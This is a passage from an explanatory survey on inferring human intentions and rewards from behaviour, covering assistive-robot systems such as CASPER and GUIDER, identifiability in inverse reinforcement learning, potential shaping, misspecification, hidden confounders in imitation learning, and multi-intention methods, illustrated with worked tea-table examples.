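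In terms of Bayes' rule, the vision-language model gives CASPER a better prior. People rarely pour pasta into sweetener boxes, so a brief movement towards the box is weak evidence that the user wants to pour it there. The same prior would count against someone who had emptied the box and wanted to keep pasta in it. Requiring several answers to agree might not help this person, because they all come from the same model, which could make the same mistake each time. The user's best protection is being able to decline the suggestion.

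CASPER's inferences improved as it received more of the user's steering input, but they improved little after about 100 time steps. At 40 steps in the toy task, the gripper could still have been heading for either a basket or a bag, and CASPER made no suggestion. By 100 steps, it could identify which one the user wanted. Some participants complained that the robot was slow, or that it identified what they wanted but failed to do it. None of the participants had a disability, so the study doesn't show how well CASPER would work for many of the people it might help most.

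*Assistron*, by Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), avoids much of this guesswork by having users say what they want. The robot makes the large movements itself and asks for help with delicate ones.

### What the robot can grasp and what the person wants

GUIDER relies more on what the robot's gripper can do. Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation*, designed it to work without a list of possible targets. It uses a camera to find objects that stand out and three geometric tests to check whether the gripper could hold them. As the user steers, GUIDER raises the probability that an object is the target if the gripper is close and approaching, and lowers it if the gripper is far away or receding.

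Five people each did five tasks with a simulated robot. In one task, they first had to try to pick up a coffee can that was too big for the gripper, and were then told to take a piece of fruit instead. GUIDER identified the fruit a median of 23.6 seconds before the end of the task, compared with 7.8 seconds for Trajectron, a system that predicts where the arm is going. In the other four tasks, the two systems' timing did not differ significantly.

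The fruit result is weaker evidence that GUIDER inferred intention, because it ranked the fruit first in its initial assessment of the scene, before the participants began steering the arm towards the can. It correctly predicted what they would end up grasping, but they were initially trying to grasp the can. People often attempt things that turn out to be impossible, so a system that rules out every infeasible action will misread them. It must account for what the person believes is possible, which is the sense of affordance that Norman thought mattered to designers.

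Kenny, Contreras and colleagues (2026) tested an updated version of *GUIDER* on recordings of one person steering a real robot arm. The person made tea, fetched medicine and packed belongings into a bag, making 20 grasps in total. The correct target was among GUIDER's candidates every time. On average, GUIDER ranked it first after 3.7 seconds of updating its probabilities, 49.6 seconds before the person tried to grasp it. Before updating, GUIDER needed about five seconds to analyse each scene.

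The most difficult targets were tea bags, which were small, close together and almost identical. In one case, GUIDER ranked the correct bag first only 67.4% of the time after first identifying it, compared with an average of 96.4% across all grasps. Kenny and colleagues didn't run a competing system on these recordings. GUIDER also didn't help the person during the tasks, so it is not yet clear whether its early predictions would make the work easier.

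The updated version of GUIDER can also predict which part of an object the person will grasp, such as the handle of a water jug. This is enough to help with the grasp, but the person may want the jug to fill a teacup or to water a plant, and GUIDER has no variable that distinguishes these goals.

### Four reasons to pick up a cup

A guest could pick up a cup to drink from it, clear it away, pass it to someone or hide it. Suppose all four intentions are equally likely and lead to the same grasp. Baltazar's method might identify the grasp with near certainty, and GUIDER might predict it several seconds in advance, but the probability of each intention would still be 25%. If nobody else is within reach, an observer can rule out passing, which raises the probability of each remaining intention to about 33%.

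CASPER's vision-language model might infer the intended action more accurately if it used cues such as the cup being full or the other plates being in the sink. The same kind of evidence helped viewers in the tea-table study. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing what people usually do in such scenes, not just that the cup affords drinking and clearing.

The cup's next movement would help more. If it goes to the guest's mouth, she is probably drinking, and if it goes into someone else's hand, she is passing it. If she puts it behind the teapot, she may be hiding a chipped cup from the host or moving a hot one away from a child. A robot that matched the effect by putting the cup there too would serve either purpose as long as everyone stayed where they were. If the host and the child swapped seats, the robot would need to know which of them the guest had in mind.

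## Why demonstrations leave the demonstrator's reward undetermined

A robot that sees a guest put a cup behind the teapot may have missed something, such as a chip in the rim or a child across the table. But even if it saw every state and action, and watched long enough to know exactly how often the guest takes each action in each state, it still couldn't tell which reward function she is pursuing.

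Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring that reward function. The learner knows the possible states and actions, the transition model and, usually, the discount factor γ. It observes the demonstrator's policy and looks for a reward function that would lead someone to behave that way, as Baltazar did in the recycling game. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one candidate. When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000, they acknowledged that the reward function often isn't identifiable. Skalse (2025) points out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner needs the right reward function to find out what a person wants, though any reward function that produces the person's behaviour is enough to copy it.

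### Two guests and one cup

Suppose a kitchen has two states, one with the cup on the table and one with the cup in the sink. A guest can leave the cup where it is or move it to the other place. The discount factor is 0.9, so a point at the next step is worth 0.9 points now. Nadia likes a clear table and gets a point for every step that begins with the cup in the sink. Omar doesn't care where the cup is, but he enjoys moving it to the sink and hates moving it back.

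| Where the cup is and what the guest does | Nadia's reward | Omar's reward |
|---|---|---|
| On the table, leaves it | 0 | 0 |
| On the table, carries it to the sink | 0 | 9 |
| In the sink, leaves it | 1 | 0 |
| In the sink, carries it back | 1 | −9 |

Both guests, Nadia and Omar, carry the cup to the sink and leave it there, but their rewards differ. Nadia gets nothing when she carries it there, then one point at every later step. With a discount of 0.9 per step, those points are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. Omar gets 9 points immediately.

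The two guests' preferences are also equally strong. For both guests, the better action scores 0.9 points more than the other wherever the cup is, assuming they choose well afterwards. Under the noisy-rational rule they would therefore make the same mistakes equally often, so a robot could not tell them apart even after watching them for years.

### Why shaping changes nothing

Omar's reward function comes from Nadia's by a transformation called potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999:

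R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state. The potential, Φ (phi), can assign any number to each state. In the kitchen, Φ is 0 for the table and 10 for the sink. Carrying the cup to the sink earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 points, and leaving it there earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0.

Over a whole sequence of states, starting from s₀, the added terms are:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

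The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. The discount shrinks the last term towards zero, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. This value depends only on where the agent starts. Every plan from the same starting point therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best plan does not change.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly which changes to a reward function preserve the ranking of all policies. These changes are shaping, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

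A perfectly optimal guest reveals even less about her reward. If she always carries the cup to the sink, the learner can't tell whether she cares about it a great deal, only slightly, or not at all, since every policy is optimal when every reward is zero. A guest who sometimes slips is more informative, because the frequency of her slips indicates how much she prefers one action to another.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described everything that such a guest leaves open. They assumed that the agent earns a bonus for keeping her choices varied, which leads her to follow the noisy-rational rule. A number λ (lambda) sets the size of the bonus and does the same job as 1/β. If π(a|s) is her policy and T(s′|s, a) is the transition model, then every reward function that fits her behaviour has the form:

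R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The function v gives the total value of being in each state, and the learner can choose it freely. For each choice of v, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The kitchen has two states with two actions each, so there are four unknown rewards. The two action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only two independent numbers. This leaves two numbers free, one per state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents this as a property of the model that no estimation method can overcome. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general states and actions, including continuous ones. In that setting, rewards are also undetermined for states and actions that essentially never occur.

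### Watching the same guest in another room

Suppose Nadia and Omar visit a house where the host moves any cup left on the table to the sink by the next step. Carrying the cup makes no difference to Nadia there, so she does it half the time. Omar still gets 9 points for doing it, and with β at 1 he carries the cup 99.99% of the time, so the robot can now tell them apart.

The new room helps because both actions lead to the same state, so a guest who prefers one action must prefer it for its own sake. Once the learner knows how much she likes carrying the cup, it can return to the first room and work out how much she likes having the cup in the sink.

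Cao and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose a learner observes two policies that pursue the same reward function, but with different transition probabilities or discount factors. The learner can then recover the reward function up to an added constant if the two settings are "value-distinguishing". This means that the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = u(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) u(s′)

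can hold for every state and action only if w or u has the same value in every state. The symbols with a tilde belong to the second setting. Each side is a change to the rewards that would go unnoticed in one of the settings, so the condition rules out any change that would go unnoticed in both, apart from adding a constant. The two rooms satisfy it. In the host's room, the right-hand side is the same for leaving a cup on the table as for carrying it. The left-hand side must therefore be the same too, which forces w(table) to equal w(sink).

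The learner can't recover the constant, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the demonstrator's choices. It has to know both policies, both sets of transition probabilities, both discount factors and λ. In practice it has to estimate the policies from samples, and if the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in those estimates can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

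The theorem also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Suppose Omar gets his 9 points whenever the cup moves from the table to the sink, whoever moves it. Then he has no reason to get up in the host's house either, and he behaves like Nadia in both rooms. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that shaping of this kind preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities, so changing the room can't reveal the difference between his reward and Nadia's, though changing the guest's patience might.

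In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first collect demonstrations under each available set of dynamics, then under whichever set should most reduce uncertainty about the reward. This greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed in their experiments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a reward can transfer to new environments without being fully identified if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent.

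### When each context may have its own reward

All these methods change the room and keep the reward the same. But a change of context often changes what a guest wants. Nadia may want the table clear at a friend's house and not care about it in a café with waiters. We can allow for this by giving each context c its own reward function, R(s, a; c).

A learner can then infer nothing from her behaviour in one context about what she will do in another. Suppose the learner knows her policy at the friend's house exactly but has never seen her in the café. Let π₂ be any policy for the café that gives every action some chance of happening. Setting v to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula gives R(s, a; café) = λ log π₂(a|s), and a guest with that reward function follows π₂. Combined with any reward function that fits her behaviour at the friend's house, it fits everything the learner has seen and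 predicts π₂ in the café. The observations therefore don't rule out any such policy, including one in which she usually carries clean cups to the sink.

Watching her in both places doesn't make the theorem apply if her reward differs between them. The proof compares her two policies, and the reward cancels only if it is the same in both. In the two-state kitchen, each further context with its own reward adds four unknowns but only two observations, so the ambiguity grows with every context the learner visits. If the reward is shared, each further context adds two observations and no unknowns.

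Making the context part of the state changes only the notation. A single reward function then covers "cup on the table at a friend's house" and "cup on the table in a café" as separate states, but the learner has never seen the guest in any of the café states, so the same construction can assign any rewards to them.

Bayes' rule leads to the same result if the learner's prior treats the rewards in different contexts as independent. However long the learner watches her at the friend's house, its beliefs about her reward at the café don't change. People's aims may be fairly stable, but demonstrations from one context can't establish that. The learner has to assume some link between contexts, and the accuracy of its predictions about the café depends on that assumption.

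### What could link one context to another

Engineers often assume that rewards in every context are built from the same features with the same weights:

R(s, a; c) = w₁ f₁(s, a, c) + w₂ f₂(s, a, c) + …

Suppose one feature is having a clear table and another is saving someone work. Carrying a cup to the sink at the friend's house does both, and the learner infers from Nadia's behaviour that the two weights add up to 3. In a café where the waiters are paid to clear and don't want help, carrying a cup clears the table but saves nobody any work. If neither weight is negative, doing so could be worth anything from 0 to 3 points to her, depending on how the weights divide. Observing more evenings at the friend's house won't help the learner determine each weight if the two features always occur together there.

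*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that how precisely a learner can determine the reward weights depends on which feature differences the possible paths through an environment can produce. In one illustration, two grid worlds have the same features but different layouts. Teaching in the first yields a reward function that works in both, but teaching only in the second leaves ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

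Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) use a looser link in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume many agents in the same environment have different reward functions, each a mixture of a few shared components. An agent then needn't visit every state, because others will have visited the ones it missed. The same idea could apply to one person in many contexts. But the learner would still need some behaviour from each context to estimate the mixture there, so it couldn't predict what Nadia would do in a café where it had never seen her.

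Another possible link is simplicity. A learner could prefer the reward function with the shortest description, or the one that varies least between contexts. Mathematical versions of this preference include the sparsity and rank priors in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which favour functions with few non-zero terms or few underlying components. Simplicity is a sensible guide when context makes little difference, but it can mislead when context changes what an action means. The simplest rule that fits Nadia's behaviour at tea might be that cups belong in the sink, and a robot following that rule would clear the cups from a shop window. The rule "do what the host would like" is just as short in English and gives the right behaviour in the shop, but a robot with no concept of a host would need a longer description of it.

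De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes inferring some of a person's values from their other values. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is highly confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. This confidence comes from assuming that the cousin values health and knowing that scorpions can harm it, since De Font-Reaulx can't have watched how the cousin treats scorpions.

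In this account, the value of an outcome is its worth in itself plus its expected effect on other things the person values. In a hypothetical example, Miriam wants to avoid the flu but places no value on vaccination itself. If having the flu is worth −100 points to her and vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 2%, being vaccinated is worth −2 − (−10) = 8 points. It would be worth nothing if she were already immune.

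This link is promising because it explains how context can change what an action is worth while the person's basic values stay the same. Nadia may want to spare other people work wherever she is, but carrying a cup does that only in some places. The learner still has to find the basic values, though. If Miriam gets vaccinated because her employer insists on it, an observer who infers that she fears the flu will make wrong predictions about her elsewhere. The method also needs a good account of what she believes, and some basic values may depend on context. A person who usually wants to spare others work may feel differently at a family ritual where everyone is supposed to wash their own cup.

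### Goals and irrationality

Even with a single reward function for every context, the learner may not know how the guest turns it into behaviour. So far it has known that she either chooses the best action or makes slips that the noisy-rational rule describes. Real people also forget things, misjudge risks and put things off. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a learner could infer if it had to work out a person's goals and irrationality together.

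They represented a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skills and biases. They assumed that the learner knows the person's policy in every situation, so it has nothing left to observe. Even then, for any reward function, some planner turns it into that policy.

Nadia's behaviour fits several combinations of reward and planner. She may like clear tables and act sensibly to get them. She may want nothing, and have a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever her reward. She may want to make each movement for its own sake. Or she may hate clear tables but always choose the actions that least satisfy her preferences, and so clear them every time.

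When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any program that generates a sensible pair also contains what is needed to generate the policy. A few more lines can turn that policy into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward function that gives a point for each action the person takes. These absurd explanations are therefore about as short as any can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few extra lines, so simplicity can't distinguish Nadia from someone with the opposite reward and the opposite planner.

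The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to record the exact size of each of her biases. For example, people will pay more or less for something after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann use such examples to argue for this last step but don't prove it. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since the sensible explanation could be a single character in a language invented for that purpose.

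A game of poker illustrates the problem. Alice has a full house, and Bob, who has been betting confidently, can beat her only if he holds two particular tens. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and think he is unlikely to have those tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think from his manner that he does have them. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but combined with these different beliefs they lead to the same call.

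A person who knew Alice would probably not be puzzled for long. People often judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they don't learn these from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will let a learner infer the rest. Even modest assumptions would help with Nadia. If adults can usually put a cup where they want it, and usually have some reason for moving it, then she is neither getting the opposite of what she wants nor moving the cup for no reason. The learner would still have to decide between her and Omar.

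### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

A learner that makes modest assumptions about people will get some of them wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a small mistake can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for two that rank all policies identically, to 1, for exact opposites. If the learner has the discount factor even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 from the true one, which means that the two are almost unrelated. The same is true of the transition probabilities.

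In the kitchen example, suppose the learner thinks Nadia's discount factor is 0.89 when it is actually 0.90. It sees her carry the cup to the sink and leave it there. One reward function that fits this behaviour gives 890 points for carrying the cup to the sink, −109 for each step that she leaves it there and −999 for carrying it back. With a factor of 0.89, the losses from leaving it there add up to about 882, so putting the cup in the sink gains her about 8 points overall. With a factor of 0.90, they add up to 981, so it loses her 91 points. A robot that planned with these rewards and the correct factor would leave cups on the table and take out any that were already in the sink.

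These numbers result from shaping. The learner has applied a potential of 1,000 with the wrong discount factor, so the terms that should cancel leave a remainder much larger than the one point Nadia gets for a clear table.

Small errors in the policy can be just as harmful. If Nadia slightly prefers the sink, she might carry the cup 50.5% of the time, and if she slightly prefers the table, 49.5%. A learner with a few hundred observations could easily confuse the two. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the overall size of the rewards, so these preferences count as opposites. A mistake about β is harmless by this measure because it scales every inferred reward by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

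These are worst-case results. The learner need not choose the reward function with the 890 points, and a learner that preferred small numbers would have chosen Nadia's. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate reward functions could avoid some of these problems, but the remaining candidates must include the true reward function. They also recommend checking inferred rewards carefully and combining IRL with other sources of data.

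### The closed café and the late paper

Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, collected more everyday examples in an essay on IRL. In one, someone walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes people know everything relevant will conclude that this person wanted a walk. This is the same mistake as assuming that a guest knows her cup is empty, and it will lead to others, such as recommending a scenic route to someone who needs coffee.

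In another example, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Finishing it would bring her a reward, but doing the tedious work loses her one point. The reward shrinks slightly with each day she delays, so a fully rational Alice would write the paper on the first day or not at all. Instead, she leaves it until the last possible day, as many people who care about their work do.

Steinhardt and Evans gave her behaviour to two versions of an IRL program. One assumed that she was rational apart from random slips. After six days of observing her relax, it assigned a high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finally wrote the paper, the program attributed her behaviour to a high level of randomness, and its estimate of the reward was not much higher than before the first observation.

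The other version allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to whatever is immediate and so keep postponing what they had planned to do. It never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. Both versions were given the same nine days of data, so their conclusions differed only because of their assumptions about procrastination. For most of that time, more data increased the probability that the first version assigned to a false conclusion.

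Checking a model's predictions may not expose an error like this. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but a few small errors about how the person pursues it could score lower. Steinhardt and Evans consider it reasonable to object that someone working towards a goal does the boring task in a particular way, which a more detailed comparison would pick up. But they point out that in language modelling, simpler models had sometimes predicted better than ones based on a more plausible underlying mechanism.

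### Learning how someone is mistaken

A learner may be able to infer what mistakes a person tends to make by observing them on a task whose goal is already known. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) did this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* for mistaken beliefs about dynamics, meaning the effects of one's actions. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road probably didn't want to skid, but steered in a way that would have been sensible on a road with more grip.

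Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed and seemed to underestimate gravity. The researchers knew where each player was supposed to land, so they could search for a version of the game's physics in which the players' choices would have made sense. The version they found ran more slowly than the real game.

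To help players, the program worked out what they expected each key press to do, then took the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed less. Asked whether their intended actions were carried out, they gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7 with help and 2.75 without it.

Reddy and colleagues tried to infer the reward of a simulated person who had false beliefs about how to move around a grid. Standard IRL, which assumed that the person understood the grid, couldn't recover the reward. The researchers could recover it when they first learned the person's beliefs from tasks with known rewards. Learning beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, which fits Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

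One known task isn't enough to infer a person's beliefs about the dynamics. If the learner has only seen the person heading for one destination, it can explain every move by supposing that they think all moves lead there. Several tasks rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain the person's moves in all of them. Here the beliefs about the dynamics stay fixed while the known rewards vary, whereas in Cao and colleagues' theorem the reward stays fixed while the dynamics vary.

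*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses supervised learning to infer rewards from behaviour, without specifying in advance how people fall short of the best choice. However, it relies on new people resembling those in its training data.

Beliefs also matter for predicting what someone will do when circumstances change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour leaves undetermined about its model of the world, including how rewards relate to everything else in that model. Two agents may act alike because their models agree about familiar situations, but act differently in a new situation where their models disagree.

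Reddy and colleagues' method depends on a person's beliefs staying the same from one task to the next. They thought this reasonable for someone who has practised with a system and still finds it hard to control. But once a new player has crashed enough times to learn how strong gravity is in the game, a program that still corrects for the old mistake will start to introduce errors.

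## When the learner does not see the relevant context

A robot watching Nadia from a corner of the kitchen may have a camera that shows her hand and the cup but not the rest of the table. It will record that she carried the cup to the sink, but not the empty plates from which she knew tea was over. A wider view would include the plates, but also the tablecloth and the clock, and the robot might learn to clear cups whenever it sees a blue tablecloth instead of when the plates are empty.

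### An average of several policies

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, in which the learner estimates how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state and then acts in the same proportions. Suppose a guest's action a depends on the state s, which the learner sees, and on a context c, which it doesn't. In state s, the probability that the context is c and that she takes action a is P(c | s) × π(a | s, c). Adding this up over every possible context gives the proportion that the learner records:

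π(a | s) = Σ P(c | s) π(a | s, c)

The learner's policy is therefore an average of the guest's policies in different contexts, weighted by how often each context occurred in that state.

A robot arm for people who can't lift a cup might learn from recordings of a guest at tea, with "drinking" translated into bringing the cup to the user's lips. In the recordings, 70% of the guest's grasps came during tea, when she always drank, and 30% came afterwards, when she always cleared the cup away. If the camera showed only her hand and an opaque cup, the robot would clear 30% of the time both during and after tea. It would take away three in ten of its user's full cups, and after tea it would bring seven in ten dirty cups to the user's lips.

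If the robot meets the two scenes as often as the guest did, it will do what she would have done 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always choosing the more common action would raise this to 70%, but the robot would never clear the table. More recordings from the same camera would only make the estimate of the 30% more precise.

The weights also depend on when the researchers filmed. If they had filmed mostly at the end of meals, the robot would clear most cups, even though the guest's habits were the same. But a visible clue can make the averaging harmless. If the cup were transparent, and always full during tea and empty afterwards, each state would occur in only one context, so there would be only one policy to average.

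### When copying works despite a hidden cause

A hidden cause doesn't matter if it affects which action a person chooses but not the result. Suppose the guest washes cups with her left hand whenever her right wrist aches. The robot can't tell when her wrist aches, so it picks a hand at random, using each as often as she did, and the cups still come out clean.

The end of tea is different, because it affects both what the guest does and whether it helps. Even so, the robot may manage without seeing everything she saw. Suppose the host whispers to her to start clearing once everyone's cup is empty. The robot can't hear the whisper, but it can see the cups, and they determine whether clearing is welcome. If it copies how often she clears when the cups are empty and when they are full, it will do as well as she does.

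*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) turns this reasoning into a test using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Deleting the arrows that leave the action removes its influence on the outcome, so any remaining connection between the two comes from shared causes. If the learner can see facts that block every such connection, it can match the demonstrator's results by copying her behaviour given those facts. If no such facts exist, the diagram alone can't guarantee successful imitation, although the particular probabilities in the demonstrations sometimes make it possible. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the approach to tasks with several decisions.

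The test is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. For example, someone who forgets that the host sometimes whispers for other reasons, such as an approaching thunderstorm, may wrongly conclude that seeing the cups is enough.

The learner can also go wrong when a cause is hidden from both it and the demonstrator. If the table wobbles, it may shift the cup and jolt the guest's hand at the same moment, and a learner could mistake the jolt for a response to the cup's new position. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) deals with such noise by using the earlier part of the recording. What happened before the wobble helps predict where the cup will be but can't be affected by the wobble. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. The method outperformed earlier causal approaches to imitation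 in simulated control tasks.

### Sorting demonstrations by intention

A learner that can't see the context may still detect that the demonstrations fall into groups. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) assumes that each demonstration follows one of several reward functions, with no labels to show which. Its learner starts with a chosen number of intentions and gives each a random reward function and a share of the demonstrations. It then alternates between two steps.

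In one step, the learner uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each intention is to have produced each demonstration. It multiplies the intention's estimated share of the demonstrations by the probability of each action in the demonstration under that intention's policy. In the other step, it updates the shares and runs inverse reinforcement learning once for each intention, using all the demonstrations and weighting each by the probability that the intention produced it.

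Suppose the learner currently estimates that guests are drinking in 70% of demonstrations and clearing in 30%. In one demonstration, a guest takes a cup by the body and carries it to the sink. The learner's policy for drinkers gives these actions probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and its policy for clearers gives them 0.7 and 0.8. The products are 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.028 for drinking and 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168 for clearing, so the probability that the guest was clearing is 0.168 / (0.028 + 0.168), or about 86%. When the learner next updates its reward functions, it counts this as 0.86 of a demonstration of clearing and 0.14 of one of drinking.

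Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried this on 12 paths across a small grid with puddles. Five came from a simulated traveller who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The learner started with five intentions and ended with two distinct policies and three duplicates. It gave one ambiguous path from the second traveller a 30% chance of coming from the first, which is reasonable because someone who ignores puddles can still miss them by chance.

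In another experiment, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, one of which was to hit every other car while staying on the road. The learner then watched a new drive by someone who avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road. It estimated the probability that the new drive belonged to each group of earlier drives, averaged the groups' reward functions using those probabilities as weights, and planned its own driving from the result. It did better than both a learner that used only the new drive and one that treated all the drives as having the same intention.

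*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, by Yu, Yu and colleagues, describes PEMIRL, a system that uses a context variable instead of a fixed list of intentions. PEMIRL infers this variable from a demonstration and feeds it into its reward function. It trains on unlabelled demonstrations of many related tasks and can then infer a reward function for a new task of the same kind from a single demonstration.

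The researchers tested whether PEMIRL had learned the goal by changing the surroundings after the demonstration. In a maze, they moved a wall from the left to the right. The best competing method, which learned a policy directly, got stuck at the wall, while a simulated agent using PEMIRL's reward function went around it. They also disabled and shortened two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". With PEMIRL's reward function, the ant learned to walk in the demonstrated direction on its other two legs.

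Despite its name, the context variable describes what the demonstrator was doing, not the circumstances that led them to do it. The groups in Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method have the same limitation. With either method, a robot could recognise clearing after watching someone carry a cup to the sink. But alone at the tea table, it would know only that guests sometimes want to drink and sometimes want to clear. It would still have to learn that empty plates are a reason to clear.

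### Steps that several intentions share

Grouping is harder when people with different intentions do many of the same things. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) gives the example of a driver whose routes to three destinations follow the same road until the first exit. The paper calls a combination of state and action that belongs to more than one intention a "shared pair". Grasping the cup is a shared pair for drinking and clearing.

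Two earlier methods, InfoGAIL and IntentionGAIL, reward an imitator for resembling the demonstrations and for making it clear which intention it is following. When several intentions share a state-action pair, the pair doesn't show which one the imitator is following, so even a perfect copy gets less reward. The penalty is proportional to the logarithm of the number of intentions that share the pair, so it is twice as large for four intentions as for two. Bighashdel and colleagues' method, EM-GAIL, checks the imitation of each intention separately and, in the ideal case, gives a shared pair the full reward.

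In a simulated driving task with two destinations, the researchers varied how much the routes overlapped. They scored separability from 0 to 1 by how well a standard clustering method could distinguish the two intentions. The earlier methods imitated the drivers well until separability fell below about 0.2, then deteriorated. EM-GAIL was much less affected. A method that assumed a single intention failed throughout.

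In another task, a simulated robot arm reached for one of several coloured balls. The table gives the percentage of demonstrated steps that each method matched to the right intention.

| Number of possible targets | InfoGAIL and IntentionGAIL | EM-GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 52.4% | 96.8% |

When all four intentions are equally likely to produce a step, even a perfect method can only guess which one is behind it. EM-GAIL's 96.8% therefore suggests that such steps were rare in this task. An observer who sees only the grasp of a cup, by contrast, has to guess. EM-GAIL also requires the number of intentions to be specified in advance.

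### Intentions that change partway through

All these methods assume that the intention stays the same throughout a demonstration, but a guest may drink her tea and then clear the table. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) allows the intention to change from one step to the next, with a probability that depends on the current intention. Zhu and colleagues applied the method to recordings of ten thirsty mice that moved freely through a dark labyrinth for seven hours.

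The method found two intentions. One led the mice to the water, and the other led them back to the entrance, where they tended to stay. The first was more likely at the start of a trip, and the second later on. Zhu and colleagues labelled them "thirsty" and "tired". "Thirsty" is easy to defend, because these mice had been short of water and went straight to it. "Tired" is more doubtful, since a mouse that had drunk enough, or felt safer near the entrance, might behave the same way.

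The number of intentions inferred can also depend on the researcher's judgement. In a task where mice chose between two water spouts, a statistical criterion supported either two or three intentions. Zhu and colleagues chose three because this made more biological sense.

*IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) went further by letting changes of intention depend on the state as well. Its model has a policy for actions, π(a | s, x), and a rule for the next intention, ζ(x′ | s, x), where s is the state and x is the current intention. A learner with such a rule could discover that guests tend to start clearing when the plates are empty, if it can see the plates. It could then choose an intention at a new table without first watching someone else.

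In one test, simulated experts visited three landmarks in any order, so they sometimes went in opposite directions from the same place. The experts scored 22.3 on average, IDIL scored 20.6, and an established method with no variable for intention scored 6.1. When Seo and Unhelkar labelled the intentions in a fifth of the demonstrations, IDIL identified the current intention 93% of the time in the landmark task, and 60% in a box-moving task with human demonstrators, where guessing would be right about 20% of the time. But IDIL needs a complete list of possible intentions, so it can't discover one that isn't on the list.

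### Which features did the teacher mean?

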